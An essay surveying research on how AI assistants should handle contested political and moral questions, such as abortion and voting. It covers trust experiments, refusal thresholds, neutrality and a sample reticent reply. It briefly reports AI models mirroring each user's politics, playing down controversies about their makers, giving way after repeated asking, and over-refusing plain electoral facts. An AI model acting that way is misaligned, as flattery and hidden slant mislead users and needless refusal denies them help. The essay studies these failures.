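A single reply shows little about how trust develops over a conversation. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each student talked for at least five rounds with one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The balanced chatbot answered every point with one argument for it and one against. Of the other two, one always agreed and one always disagreed.

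| Chatbot | Students | Average trust, out of 7 | Changed their stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 5.49 | 31% |
| Agreeing | 27 | 5.17 | 33% |
| Opposing | 27 | 4.56 | 59% |

Students trusted the opposing chatbot significantly less than either of the others. The experiment found no significant difference in trust between the balanced and agreeing chatbots, but with fewer than 30 students in each group, it could easily have missed a modest one.

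The trust score averaged ratings of how impartial, objective and credible the chatbot's advice seemed. This measure favoured the balanced chatbot, which was instructed to be impartial. The agreeing chatbot's score is more surprising, since it would have agreed just as readily with the opposite view. Students couldn't discover this because they saw only their own conversations.

The opposing chatbot poorly represents a model with a settled opinion, because it had to keep disagreeing even when a student came to agree with it. Two students noticed that it had changed its position, and one called it unreliable because of this. A model that consistently defended one view might earn more trust. Students completed the survey after a second discussion, in which a research assistant also disagreed with them, and this may have affected how they remembered the chatbot. Song and colleagues warn that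 their results may not apply to subjects tied to politics, religion or identity.

### When a chatbot's party and position don't match

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement doesn't always bring trust. In the experiment, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. They then had a short conversation with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke for one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them.

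The researchers measured affective polarisation, which is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Before the conversation, the average gap was 47.5 points on scales from 0 to 100. The table shows how results for three of the chatbots differed from those for a chatbot that agreed with the participant and was from the same party.

| Chatbot | Affective polarisation | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Trust in AI |
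|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

The other party's chatbot that agreed with participants reduced polarisation most, mainly because they felt warmer towards that party. Their own party's chatbot that disagreed with them reduced it by making them feel cooler towards their own party. The effect of the third chatbot disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly identified its stance. At least four weeks later, none of the differences in affective polarisation remained statistically significant.

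Participants were more satisfied with a chatbot representing the other party when it agreed with them than when it disagreed, but their trust in AI fell further when the chatbot agreed. They also rated a chatbot with an unexpected stance as a less accurate representative of the chatbot's party, so they may have thought the AI had got the party's views wrong. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the trust analysis, which makes it weaker evidence than the results on polarisation.

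Ordinary assistants don't claim to speak for a party, so the result applies to them only loosely. Users may still expect a company to have certain politics, and an answer that goes against that expectation might lower their trust even if they like the answer.

### How far a stated position changes minds

A model that argues for a position can change what people think. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, students were significantly more likely to change their stance after talking to a chatbot that opposed their view than after talking to a balanced one. The difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots wasn't statistically significant. The researchers counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change, so the opposing chatbot may have made students doubt their view more often than it persuaded them of the opposite one.

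Kim and colleagues found no comparable effect. Talking to a chatbot that disagreed with them didn't make participants' views on their chosen issue any more moderate or extreme than talking to one from their own party that agreed. They had picked issues they cared about, whereas probably few of the students felt strongly about economic growth and the environment. The conversations were also shorter, and the chatbots disagreed so politely that 46% of participants in one group didn't report that theirs had mostly disagreed.

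Evidence on whether language models change political views is also mixed. Stray and colleagues say they can, citing work by Lin and colleagues (2025) on conversations meant to persuade voters and by Bai and colleagues (2025) on AI-written messages about policy. Kim and colleagues cite Velez, Green and Sevi (2025), who found that chatbots offering voting advice informed young voters without a party but seldom swayed them. A model's influence seems to depend on its task and on how firmly the user already holds a view.

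Balanced information can change minds too. Stray and colleagues cite Mernyk and colleagues (2026), who tested a nonpartisan AI voter guide that drew on identified sources. People found the guide trustworthy, and it affected how they intended to vote. A developer whose model summarizes the competing views instead of taking a position may therefore reduce the model's influence, but shouldn't expect to remove it.

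Removing all influence wouldn't be desirable either, according to Stray and colleagues. A model that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide the facts most likely to do so. They think that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people.

This objection is strongest for arguments that users can check. A verdict may also persuade people because they think the model knows best. The one-sided arguments in the approval study and the opposing chatbot both combined a position with reasons for it, so neither can separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of trust in the model. Researchers could give two groups the same overview of the abortion debate and add the model's verdict for only one of them. Any extra change in that group's views would come from the verdict.

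### The missing comparison with refusals

None of these experiments compares a flat refusal, a balanced survey and a stated opinion on the same political question. Stray and colleagues compared balanced surveys with one-sided arguments but left out refusals. Zheng and colleagues tested refusals but not balanced surveys, and Silver and Shaw compared silence with disagreement in interactions between people.

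Together, the results suggest that most users would prefer a survey of views to a flat refusal. People on both sides mostly approved of the survey, while users in other experiments rated flat refusals very poorly. Of the very high ratings for surveys, 16% came with praise for engaging with a controversial topic instead of refusing.

It is harder to predict whether users would prefer a refusal to an opinion they disagree with. Arguments for the opposing side scored just under 0.5, so readers were close to neutral about them on average. Users might rate a refusal higher because it spares them an unwelcome argument, or lower because it doesn't answer their question. Stray and colleagues have released their prompts, replies and ratings, so another team could repeat the survey with a flat refusal and an explained refusal added.

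### Earned trust and approval won by agreement

Trust is earned when users have good evidence for it, and a model's agreement is not good evidence if the model agrees with everyone. In the approval study, however, people rated arguments for their own side highest on every measure, including "I can trust this AI".

Asking readers whether a reply is fair doesn't reliably show whether it is balanced. Readers thought a reply that gave only their side was about as fair as one that gave both. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower on average for the reply that gave both sides.

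Given these approval scores, a developer who trained an assistant only on approval would end up with one that argues for each user's side. Suppose users are evenly split between two sides. If the assistant gives everybody the same one-sided argument, its average approval is about 0.61. If it gives everybody the balanced survey, the average is almost 0.69. If it works out each user's politics and argues for that side, as GPT-5.5 partly did in Timoneda's audit, the average is nearly 0.75.

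Comparing ratings from the two sides wouldn't necessarily reveal that an assistant mirrors its users. If each group rated only the replies written for it, such an assistant would score 0.74 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals, which looks almost perfectly neutral. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning replies at random, so people on both sides read the same text. To test an assistant that adapts to its users, a developer would have to show one side the replies it gave to the other.

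Researchers could test more directly whether trust is earned by showing users what the assistant told someone with the opposite view, then asking again how much they trust it. Their trust should fall if the assistant mirrors each user's views, and change little if it gives everyone the same survey of views. An assistant that gives everyone the same verdict might also keep users' trust, even when they disagree with it, since Silver and Shaw's participants usually trusted people who openly disagreed with them more than people who wouldn't take a side.

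## When declining is the better reply

When a question has a checkable answer, a model should answer only if doing so is likely to serve the user better, on average, than declining. C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. The rule needs an estimate of how likely the model is to be right and an agreed value for each outcome. People can't agree on either for a question such as whether abortion should be legal, so the case for declining there depends on ethical arguments.

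### A rule for factual questions

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong one costs 3 points, and declining costs 0.2 because the user has wasted a little time. If the model is right with probability p, the average value of answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3

The model should answer when its confidence exceeds 70%, because answering is then worth more on average than the −0.2 points for declining. An answer is worth an average of 0.6 points at 90% confidence and −0.6 at 60%.

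The same calculation works for other costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold to the ratio (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c), where the three letters w stand for the costs of declining, being right and being wrong. Here a right answer has a cost of −1, so the ratio is 1.2/4, or 30%, which is the highest chance of error worth accepting. With a right answer still worth 1 point, the threshold changes like this:

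| Situation | Wrong answer | Declining | Answer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pub quiz question | −1 | −0.2 | 40% |
| The worked case | −3 | −0.2 | 70% |
| The dose of a dangerous medicine | −19 | −0.2 | 94% |
| The worked case, for someone with nobody else to ask | −3 | −1 | 50% |

The last row is a reason to worry about over-refusal. Refusing does more harm when the user has no other source, so the model should require less confidence than usual before answering.

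*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a model only has to determine whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold, not exactly what that chance is. But it can still get this wrong if it estimates its own reliability poorly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities are far from the true ones.

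Language models have some of the self-knowledge the rule requires, but they don't always use it well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B made far fewer errors when its confidence was high. But without a set threshold, it tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the researchers gave it a threshold, it underweighted its confidence and became somewhat too cautious.

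A model can also appear to follow the rule by accident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compared models' decisions with their stated confidence. Tulu 3's and OLMo 2's decisions matched the threshold most of the time, but only because their stated confidence was nearly always high enough and they nearly always answered.

### Why the rule fails on questions of value

To apply the rule to "Should abortion be legal?", somebody has to decide what counts as a wrong answer. One option is to let users decide. Suppose each user gives 1 point to a verdict they agree with and −3 to one they don't. If half of them support legal abortion, a "yes" averages −1 and the model should decline. If 80% support it, a "yes" averages 0.2 and the model should say it. The model would then endorse any view with more than 75% support, and a large majority can still be wrong. Scoring each verdict only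 by the views of the person asking would be worse, because the best policy would be to mirror that person's views.

Some philosophers think moral questions have true answers, and they might ask the model to estimate the probability that abortion is permissible. To take a position based on that estimate, the model would still have to judge how bad each possible error would be. Someone who regards abortion as killing a child will think wrongly allowing it is far worse than wrongly banning it, while someone who regards a ban as forced pregnancy may think the opposite. Weighing these errors would mean taking a side in the debate.

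There is also no good way to check how reliable a model's moral judgements are. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They warn that these evaluations focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. Scientific American describes research in which people rated an AI model's moral advice alongside advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Marcus, a critic the magazine quotes, objects that a crowd worker's casual reaction is no better a guide than Appiah's considered view.

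MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov about training. Developers can draw a model's values from crowds, human ratings or a written constitution. Schuster and Kilov argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these sources gives enough reason to think the model's controversial verdicts are correct, or gives the developer political authority to spread them.

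### One adviser for millions of people

A teacher who tells her class how she votes may influence thirty people, and the teacher next door may tell his class the opposite. A popular assistant's influence isn't offset in this way. If 10 million people ask it about abortion in a year and its opinion changes one mind in a hundred, it will have moved 100,000 people in the same direction.

Very few people decide that direction. The philosopher Will MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that even in the leading AI companies, only a few people have primary responsibility for a model's character. Those companies also have their own interests. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. It also notes that AI persuaders are cheaper than human canvassers and don't tire.

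There is evidence that an AI model can sway users without a good argument, which makes its decision to take a position matter more. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice about a moral dilemma influenced people whether or not ChatGPT gave a reason for it. The paper concludes that the difficulty of the dilemma explains this influence better than the chatbot's skill at arguing. A verdict without reasons may therefore be enough to sway someone who is stuck.

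Non-answers influence people too. MacAskill describes four ways an assistant might respond to someone who wants ethical advice. It could say that the question is a matter of personal values and they should look into their heart, say that an AI can't advise on ethics, list the arguments various people have made, or offer to work through the considerations with them. He thinks customers would accept any of these about equally, but that the choice could make quite a big difference to the views people end up with. The first reply implies that moral questions have no better or worse answers, so it isn't neutral.

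Developers can't eliminate a model's influence on users by telling it to decline, but they can avoid pushing everyone towards one side of a dispute, a smaller but still worthwhile aim. The case for declining is strongest for elections and legislation, where small effects on many people combine into one result, and much weaker for private decisions, where each user's circumstances differ.

### Leaving users to think for themselves

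Landes, Voinea and Uszkai give a different reason to withhold a verdict in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*. In their example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she takes his word for it, or he can point at the window so that she sees for herself. An "authority machine" gives moral advice for users to accept, as in the first case, while an "inspiration machine" helps them work out the answer themselves.

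Taking someone's word is fine for the date of a battle. Landes and colleagues give three reasons why it is worse for morality:

- A person who knows that an act is wrong without understanding why won't know what to do when the next case is slightly different.
- People share a duty to help their community reason about right and wrong, and someone who always defers leaves that work to others.
- Moral judgement is a skill, and people lose skills they don't practise.

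A user who loses access to an authority machine is no better at moral decisions than before, and possibly worse. Landes and colleagues make the same complaint about an adviser that works from values the user enters, because it gives the user no reason to question them. Leuenberger (2025), cited in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026), also prefers an adviser that exposes people to competing views over one that extrapolates from their existing beliefs.

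None of this supports a flat refusal. The value of declining to take a position depends on how much help comes with it, and a flat refusal gives the user nothing to think about. Landes and colleagues favour a "Socratic" adviser that asks questions and may even make claims about the user's situation, as long as the user treats those claims as something to test.

A model that withholds a verdict can also abandon the person asking. A woman who is eight weeks pregnant and asks whether an abortion would be wrong doesn't have time for lessons in moral reasoning, and "I don't take positions on abortion" leaves her alone with the problem. A model can respect her judgement and still help her by explaining her options and the deadlines, asking what troubles her most, and pointing out a consideration she has missed. If she still wants its opinion after this, refusing may seem patronising, since she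 is an adult who can decide how much weight to give it. The best reason to refuse anyway is that an assistant's opinion may sway her more than she realises, but that is a guess about her based on how people behave on average.

### Legitimacy and whether neutrality is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) give reasons to want a neutral model, though they think no model can be fully neutral. People have conflicting values and can reasonably disagree, and a service that everyone relies on should respect them all. Stray and colleagues think the public needs several widely used AIs that people across the political divide can trust, but they don't think every AI has to be neutral.

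Critics reply that neutrality is impossible. Fisher and colleagues list several versions of this objection: a moderate position is still a political position, tolerance is a value that some people reject, and doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. For example, if abortion is illegal where the user lives, an assistant that leaves opinions unchanged helps to keep the law in place.

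In *Pretending to be Wise*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, argues that "neutrality is a definite judgment", which can be wrong like any other. Someone who says that the pro-life and pro-choice sides both have good points and ought to compromise has taken a third position in the debate. Yudkowsky accepts that people may judge the evidence to be balanced or prefer to spend their effort elsewhere, but he objects when they present either choice as a sign of superior wisdom.

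His argument is correct about replies that call the debate a draw. It has less force against a model that gives no judgement and says so. "I won't tell you which side is right" describes the model's role, and it would be true even if one side had a much stronger case. A commenter on the essay defends neutrality along these lines, as a way for someone proposing a solution to be heard by both sides.

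The political philosophers John Rawls and Joseph Raz help answer the wider objection. Rawls separated neutrality of aim, which means not intending to favour any view of how to live, from neutrality of effect, which means not favouring one in practice. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he thought neutrality of effect was impossible. Raz held that neutrality comes in degrees. A developer can accept that every policy will help somebody and still try to treat all sides the same, and outsiders can check how close it gets.

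False balance is a more practical danger. Fisher and colleagues warn that a survey that gives each side equal space can make a weak view look respectable. Someone also has to decide which views to include. Stray and colleagues compare this to Wikipedia, whose editors must decide when a view is too "fringe" to cover, but an assistant has to decide for any question a user asks. The usual remedy is to be balanced about values and blunt about facts. This works well when a dispute separates neatly into the two, but many disputes don't separate that way.

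### Doctors, teachers and civil servants

Many professionals keep their politics to themselves at work, and most people think better of them for it. A patient shouldn't have to wonder whether her doctor's advice about contraception reflects his religion. A teacher marks students who disagree with her, and a civil servant has to serve the next government as well as this one. All three have some power over people who can't easily go elsewhere.

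The comparison with doctors and civil servants supports less silence than it first appears to. Doctors routinely recommend treatments, and civil servants can be very frank with ministers in private. They withhold views outside their job, not every view that might upset someone. Yudkowsky similarly observes that judges regularly hand down verdicts and still keep their reputation for impartiality, perhaps because everyone understands that this is their job. Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a judge is therefore awkward, because a judge who declined to rule would be failing at the work. A mediator is a better model for an assistant that discusses abortion.

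Universities are another parallel. Fisher and colleagues cite the University of Chicago's 1967 Kalven report, which argued that a university should stay out of political disputes so that its members are free to join them. An assistant has no members, so its silence leaves more room only for its users to speak.

However, these professionals don't usually claim to have no opinions. An assistant that says "I have no opinion on abortion" is making a claim about itself that is hard to reconcile with how most assistants behave. Timoneda found that every system except Gemma gave some verdicts on abortion, and that these verdicts tended to shift towards the user's view.

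One defence is that verdicts like these aren't really opinions. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots aren't full participants in a discussion, because they adapt to what users type without reflecting on their own commitments. If so, "I have no opinion" may be literally true, but it would still mislead most users, who will take it to mean that the answer isn't slanted. Users may already be too ready to believe this. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which people saw medical AI systems as objective and impartial even when the systems reproduced biases from their training data.

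An appendix to *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) contains instructions that let a model decline to share its political opinions, as a person might in a professional setting, without having to deny that it has any. A developer who is unsure whether "opinions" is the right word can have the model say that its training may have left it with a leaning.

### What each kind of reply gives up

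Fisher and colleagues use five criteria to compare ways of handling a political question. Their "avoidance" is close to a partial answer, and their "reasonable pluralism" is close to a balanced survey. In the last row, the model gives a biased answer and labels it as biased.

| Reply | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | Leaves the user in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
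| Avoidance | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reasonable pluralism | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Labelled answer | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Every reply fails on two criteria, so none is best for all questions. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and some are debatable. For example, a survey that openly says it won't reach a verdict seems clear enough, even if it is long. Avoiding a question can also imply a position. If a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may think the model approves of that figure.

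### Settled facts and contested values

The question "Are humans the main cause of global warming?" is politically disputed, but it has a well-supported answer, and the model should give it. Chow's rule favors answering, because the evidence justifies high confidence and a wrong belief does real harm. The worry about influence is also weaker, because users can check the conclusion and thousands of researchers reached it without the model. Declining would be the false neutrality that Yudkowsky mocks in people who treat the evidence for natural selection as evenly balanced.

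It is hard to decide which parts of a question are factual, and reasonable people will disagree. Whether warming is an emergency depends partly on forecasts and partly on how much risk a person will accept, and whether to tax carbon depends on values as well as economics. Some people will also want more caution on questions where experts have a poor record or share a political outlook. A model can partly address their concern by stating how strong the evidence is and what would change the conclusion.

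"Should abortion be legal?" is the central case for reticence. All the arguments for reticence apply because the answer affects law, people disagree deeply about it, and no one can show that the model judges it well. The favoured reply is a balanced survey that corrects factual errors on either side and openly withholds a verdict. If a user asks for the best case for one side, the model should write it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* instructs the model to present such a case as the one its defenders would make, even if the model strongly disagrees with it.

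Many people will reject this treatment for the issue they care most about. A person who thinks abortion is murder, or that banning it violates a basic right, will see the survey as a failure to condemn something terrible. They can fairly point out that assistants condemn slavery, which people once debated too. The best reply is that a developer should treat a question as settled only when very few informed people still dispute it. That rule would have kept an assistant neutral on slavery in 1800, which is a serious flaw, though a model that followed its developer's conscience then might have defended slavery.

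### How to vote

A model has the strongest reason to withhold a verdict when a user asks a question such as "Who should I vote for?" If it nudges many voters the same way, even slightly, it can decide an election and give the company behind it power that nobody granted. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes reasonable instructions for spotting political manipulation. They allow a model to help people research issues, contact representatives or find organisations that match their existing views, but they count "vote for Party A" as advocacy.

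The model should still help the user, for example by asking which issues matter to them, setting out what each candidate has promised on those issues, and explaining how to register to vote. A model that refuses to discuss candidates at all, as Gemini did under Google's early restriction, withholds plain facts that voters need.

People disagree about whether a model should tell a user which candidate best fits her priorities. If she cares only about lower rents and wants the candidate who would build the most homes, and the candidates' plans differ clearly, naming one just applies her own test. But most voters care about several things, so the model would have to weigh them, judge whether each promise is believable and decide which issues to raise. Bias could enter at any of these steps. A cautious developer would have the model show the comparison and let the user decide which candidate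 fits best, while a less cautious one could let the model name the closest match, provided it explains its reasoning and would do the same for a supporter of any party.

### Personal dilemmas

"Should I move my father into a care home if he wants to stay in his own house?" is also a question of value, but most of the arguments for reticence don't apply to it. The answer won't change an election or a law, or put anyone's trust in the assistant's neutrality at risk. The remaining argument is concern for the user's own judgement, which supports a careful conversation more than silence.

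Forethought's *AI for decision advice* describes what that might involve. It compares replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice its author thought an ideal assistant would give in various important decisions. The models often began a detailed analysis before they had enough information to be helpful. The author wanted them to question whether the person was approaching the decision in the right way, and to mention, without pressing it, an ethical consideration the person had overlooked. In the care home case, a model could ask how safe the father is at home, whether he understands the risks, and what the user could keep up for another year.

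After that, a tentative view seems reasonable: "From what you've told me, a trial month with a carer at home looks better than moving him now, mainly because you say he'd never forgive the move." The user can see what the advice depends on and reject it. A model should be more direct if someone is in danger.

People who worry about deference would have the model ask its questions and not give an opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes the kind of conversations that concern them, some with more than 200 exchanges, in which an assistant told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers. The users kept asking whether things were okay and often adopted its judgements as their own standards. One tentative opinion is much milder than this, but a user who asks for an opinion every day may gradually start to defer in the same way. A model could reasonably give its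 view less readily to someone who has started to ask permission.

### One-word answers and vague questions

Some users demand a one-word answer. That doesn't change which questions a model should answer with a verdict, so it should reply "Yes" when someone asks whether vaccines prevent measles. On abortion, a bare "yes" would influence the user as much as any other verdict without giving any of the arguments. It is better to decline, and to do so briefly because the user wanted a short answer. The model could say, "I won't pick a side on this one, but I can give you each side's main argument in a sentence."

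The reader of a one-sided essay knows the user requested it, whereas a one-word reply looks like the model's own verdict. A model can therefore write the essay but decline to answer in one word, though a critic could object that users are entitled to choose the format. The model should also keep declining when the user asks again. If it answers on the third attempt, as several of Timoneda's systems did on Catalan independence, it withholds a position only from users who stop asking sooner.

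Other questions are too vague to answer. "Would it be wrong to end it?" might refer to a relationship, a pregnancy, a sick dog's life or the user's own life. Here the model should ask what the user means. Suppose a vague question is factual, the model is 60% sure which meaning is right, and it will answer correctly if it has understood. Under the worked values, answering now is worth −0.6 points and declining is worth −0.2. If asking deducts 0.1 points and raises the model's confidence to 90%, asking and then answering is worth 0.5.

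The model doesn't need to ask for clarification every time a question is ambiguous. Users get tired of being questioned about trivial things, and when a question has only two likely meanings, the model can often answer both in less time than it would take to ask. People will disagree about when the model should ask, but "end it" is an easy case because one possible meaning is an emergency.

### A reticent reply to the abortion question

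If a user with no known views asks "Should abortion be legal?", a good reply might read:

> My developer has trained me not to take a side on abortion, because many people ask me about it and even a small push from me could add up. I may still have picked up a leaning in training, so you may want to watch for one in what follows. A lot of the disagreement is about what we owe a fetus. Many opponents of abortion believe it has the same right to life as a newborn, so ending even an unwanted pregnancy is a grave wrong. Many supporters of legal abortion believe a fetus gains moral importance gradually, or only once it can feel or survive outside the womb. People also disagree about whether the law may make a woman stay pregnant. Supporters say nobody should have to give the use of her body to keep another alive, while opponents reply that parents have duties to their children that they don't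 have to strangers. Whatever your values, abortion is medically very safe when trained people use recommended methods, and an embryo is alive and biologically human, but neither fact settles whether abortion should be legal. Which of these disagreements do you find harder? I can give you the best case against the answer you lean towards. If you're asking because of a decision you're facing, we can talk about that instead.

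The refusal comes first so that nobody mistakes the survey for the model's whole view. The reply gives a reason, which users generally prefer, but the reason has to be true. A developer whose real motive is to avoid bad publicity shouldn't give this one. The wording presents declining as a choice rather than an inability, and by admitting that it may lean one way, the model avoids falsely claiming to have no view.

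The reply leaves out the claim that both sides have good arguments. In Silver and Shaw's experiment, this was one of the better reasons a person could give for staying out of a dispute, so omitting it may lose some trust. But the claim is a judgement on the debate, the kind Yudkowsky warns about, and a model shouldn't make one after saying it won't judge.

The middle paragraphs cover only the points on which people disagree, which keeps the reply short and helps users find the premise they doubt. One paragraph gives the opponents' view first, and the next gives the supporters' view first. Some readers will still see a slant in small choices, such as "fetus" over "unborn child". The reply includes the two facts to avoid false balance. Each is a fact that people on one side sometimes play down, and the sentence after them keeps readers from taking either as an argument for a verdict.

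The closing question gives the user something to work on, as Landes and colleagues advise. The model offers the case against the user's leaning because offering more support for it would move towards mirroring the user's view. The last sentence is for a user who isn't asking about the law but needs help with a personal dilemma, for which a survey of the public debate would be a poor substitute.

If the user replies, "Just tell me what you think", the model can be much briefer: "I know that's frustrating, but I don't give a verdict on this to anyone. If you tell me where you're stuck, I'll help with that part." The developer should let the model say "to anyone" only after testing that this is true.
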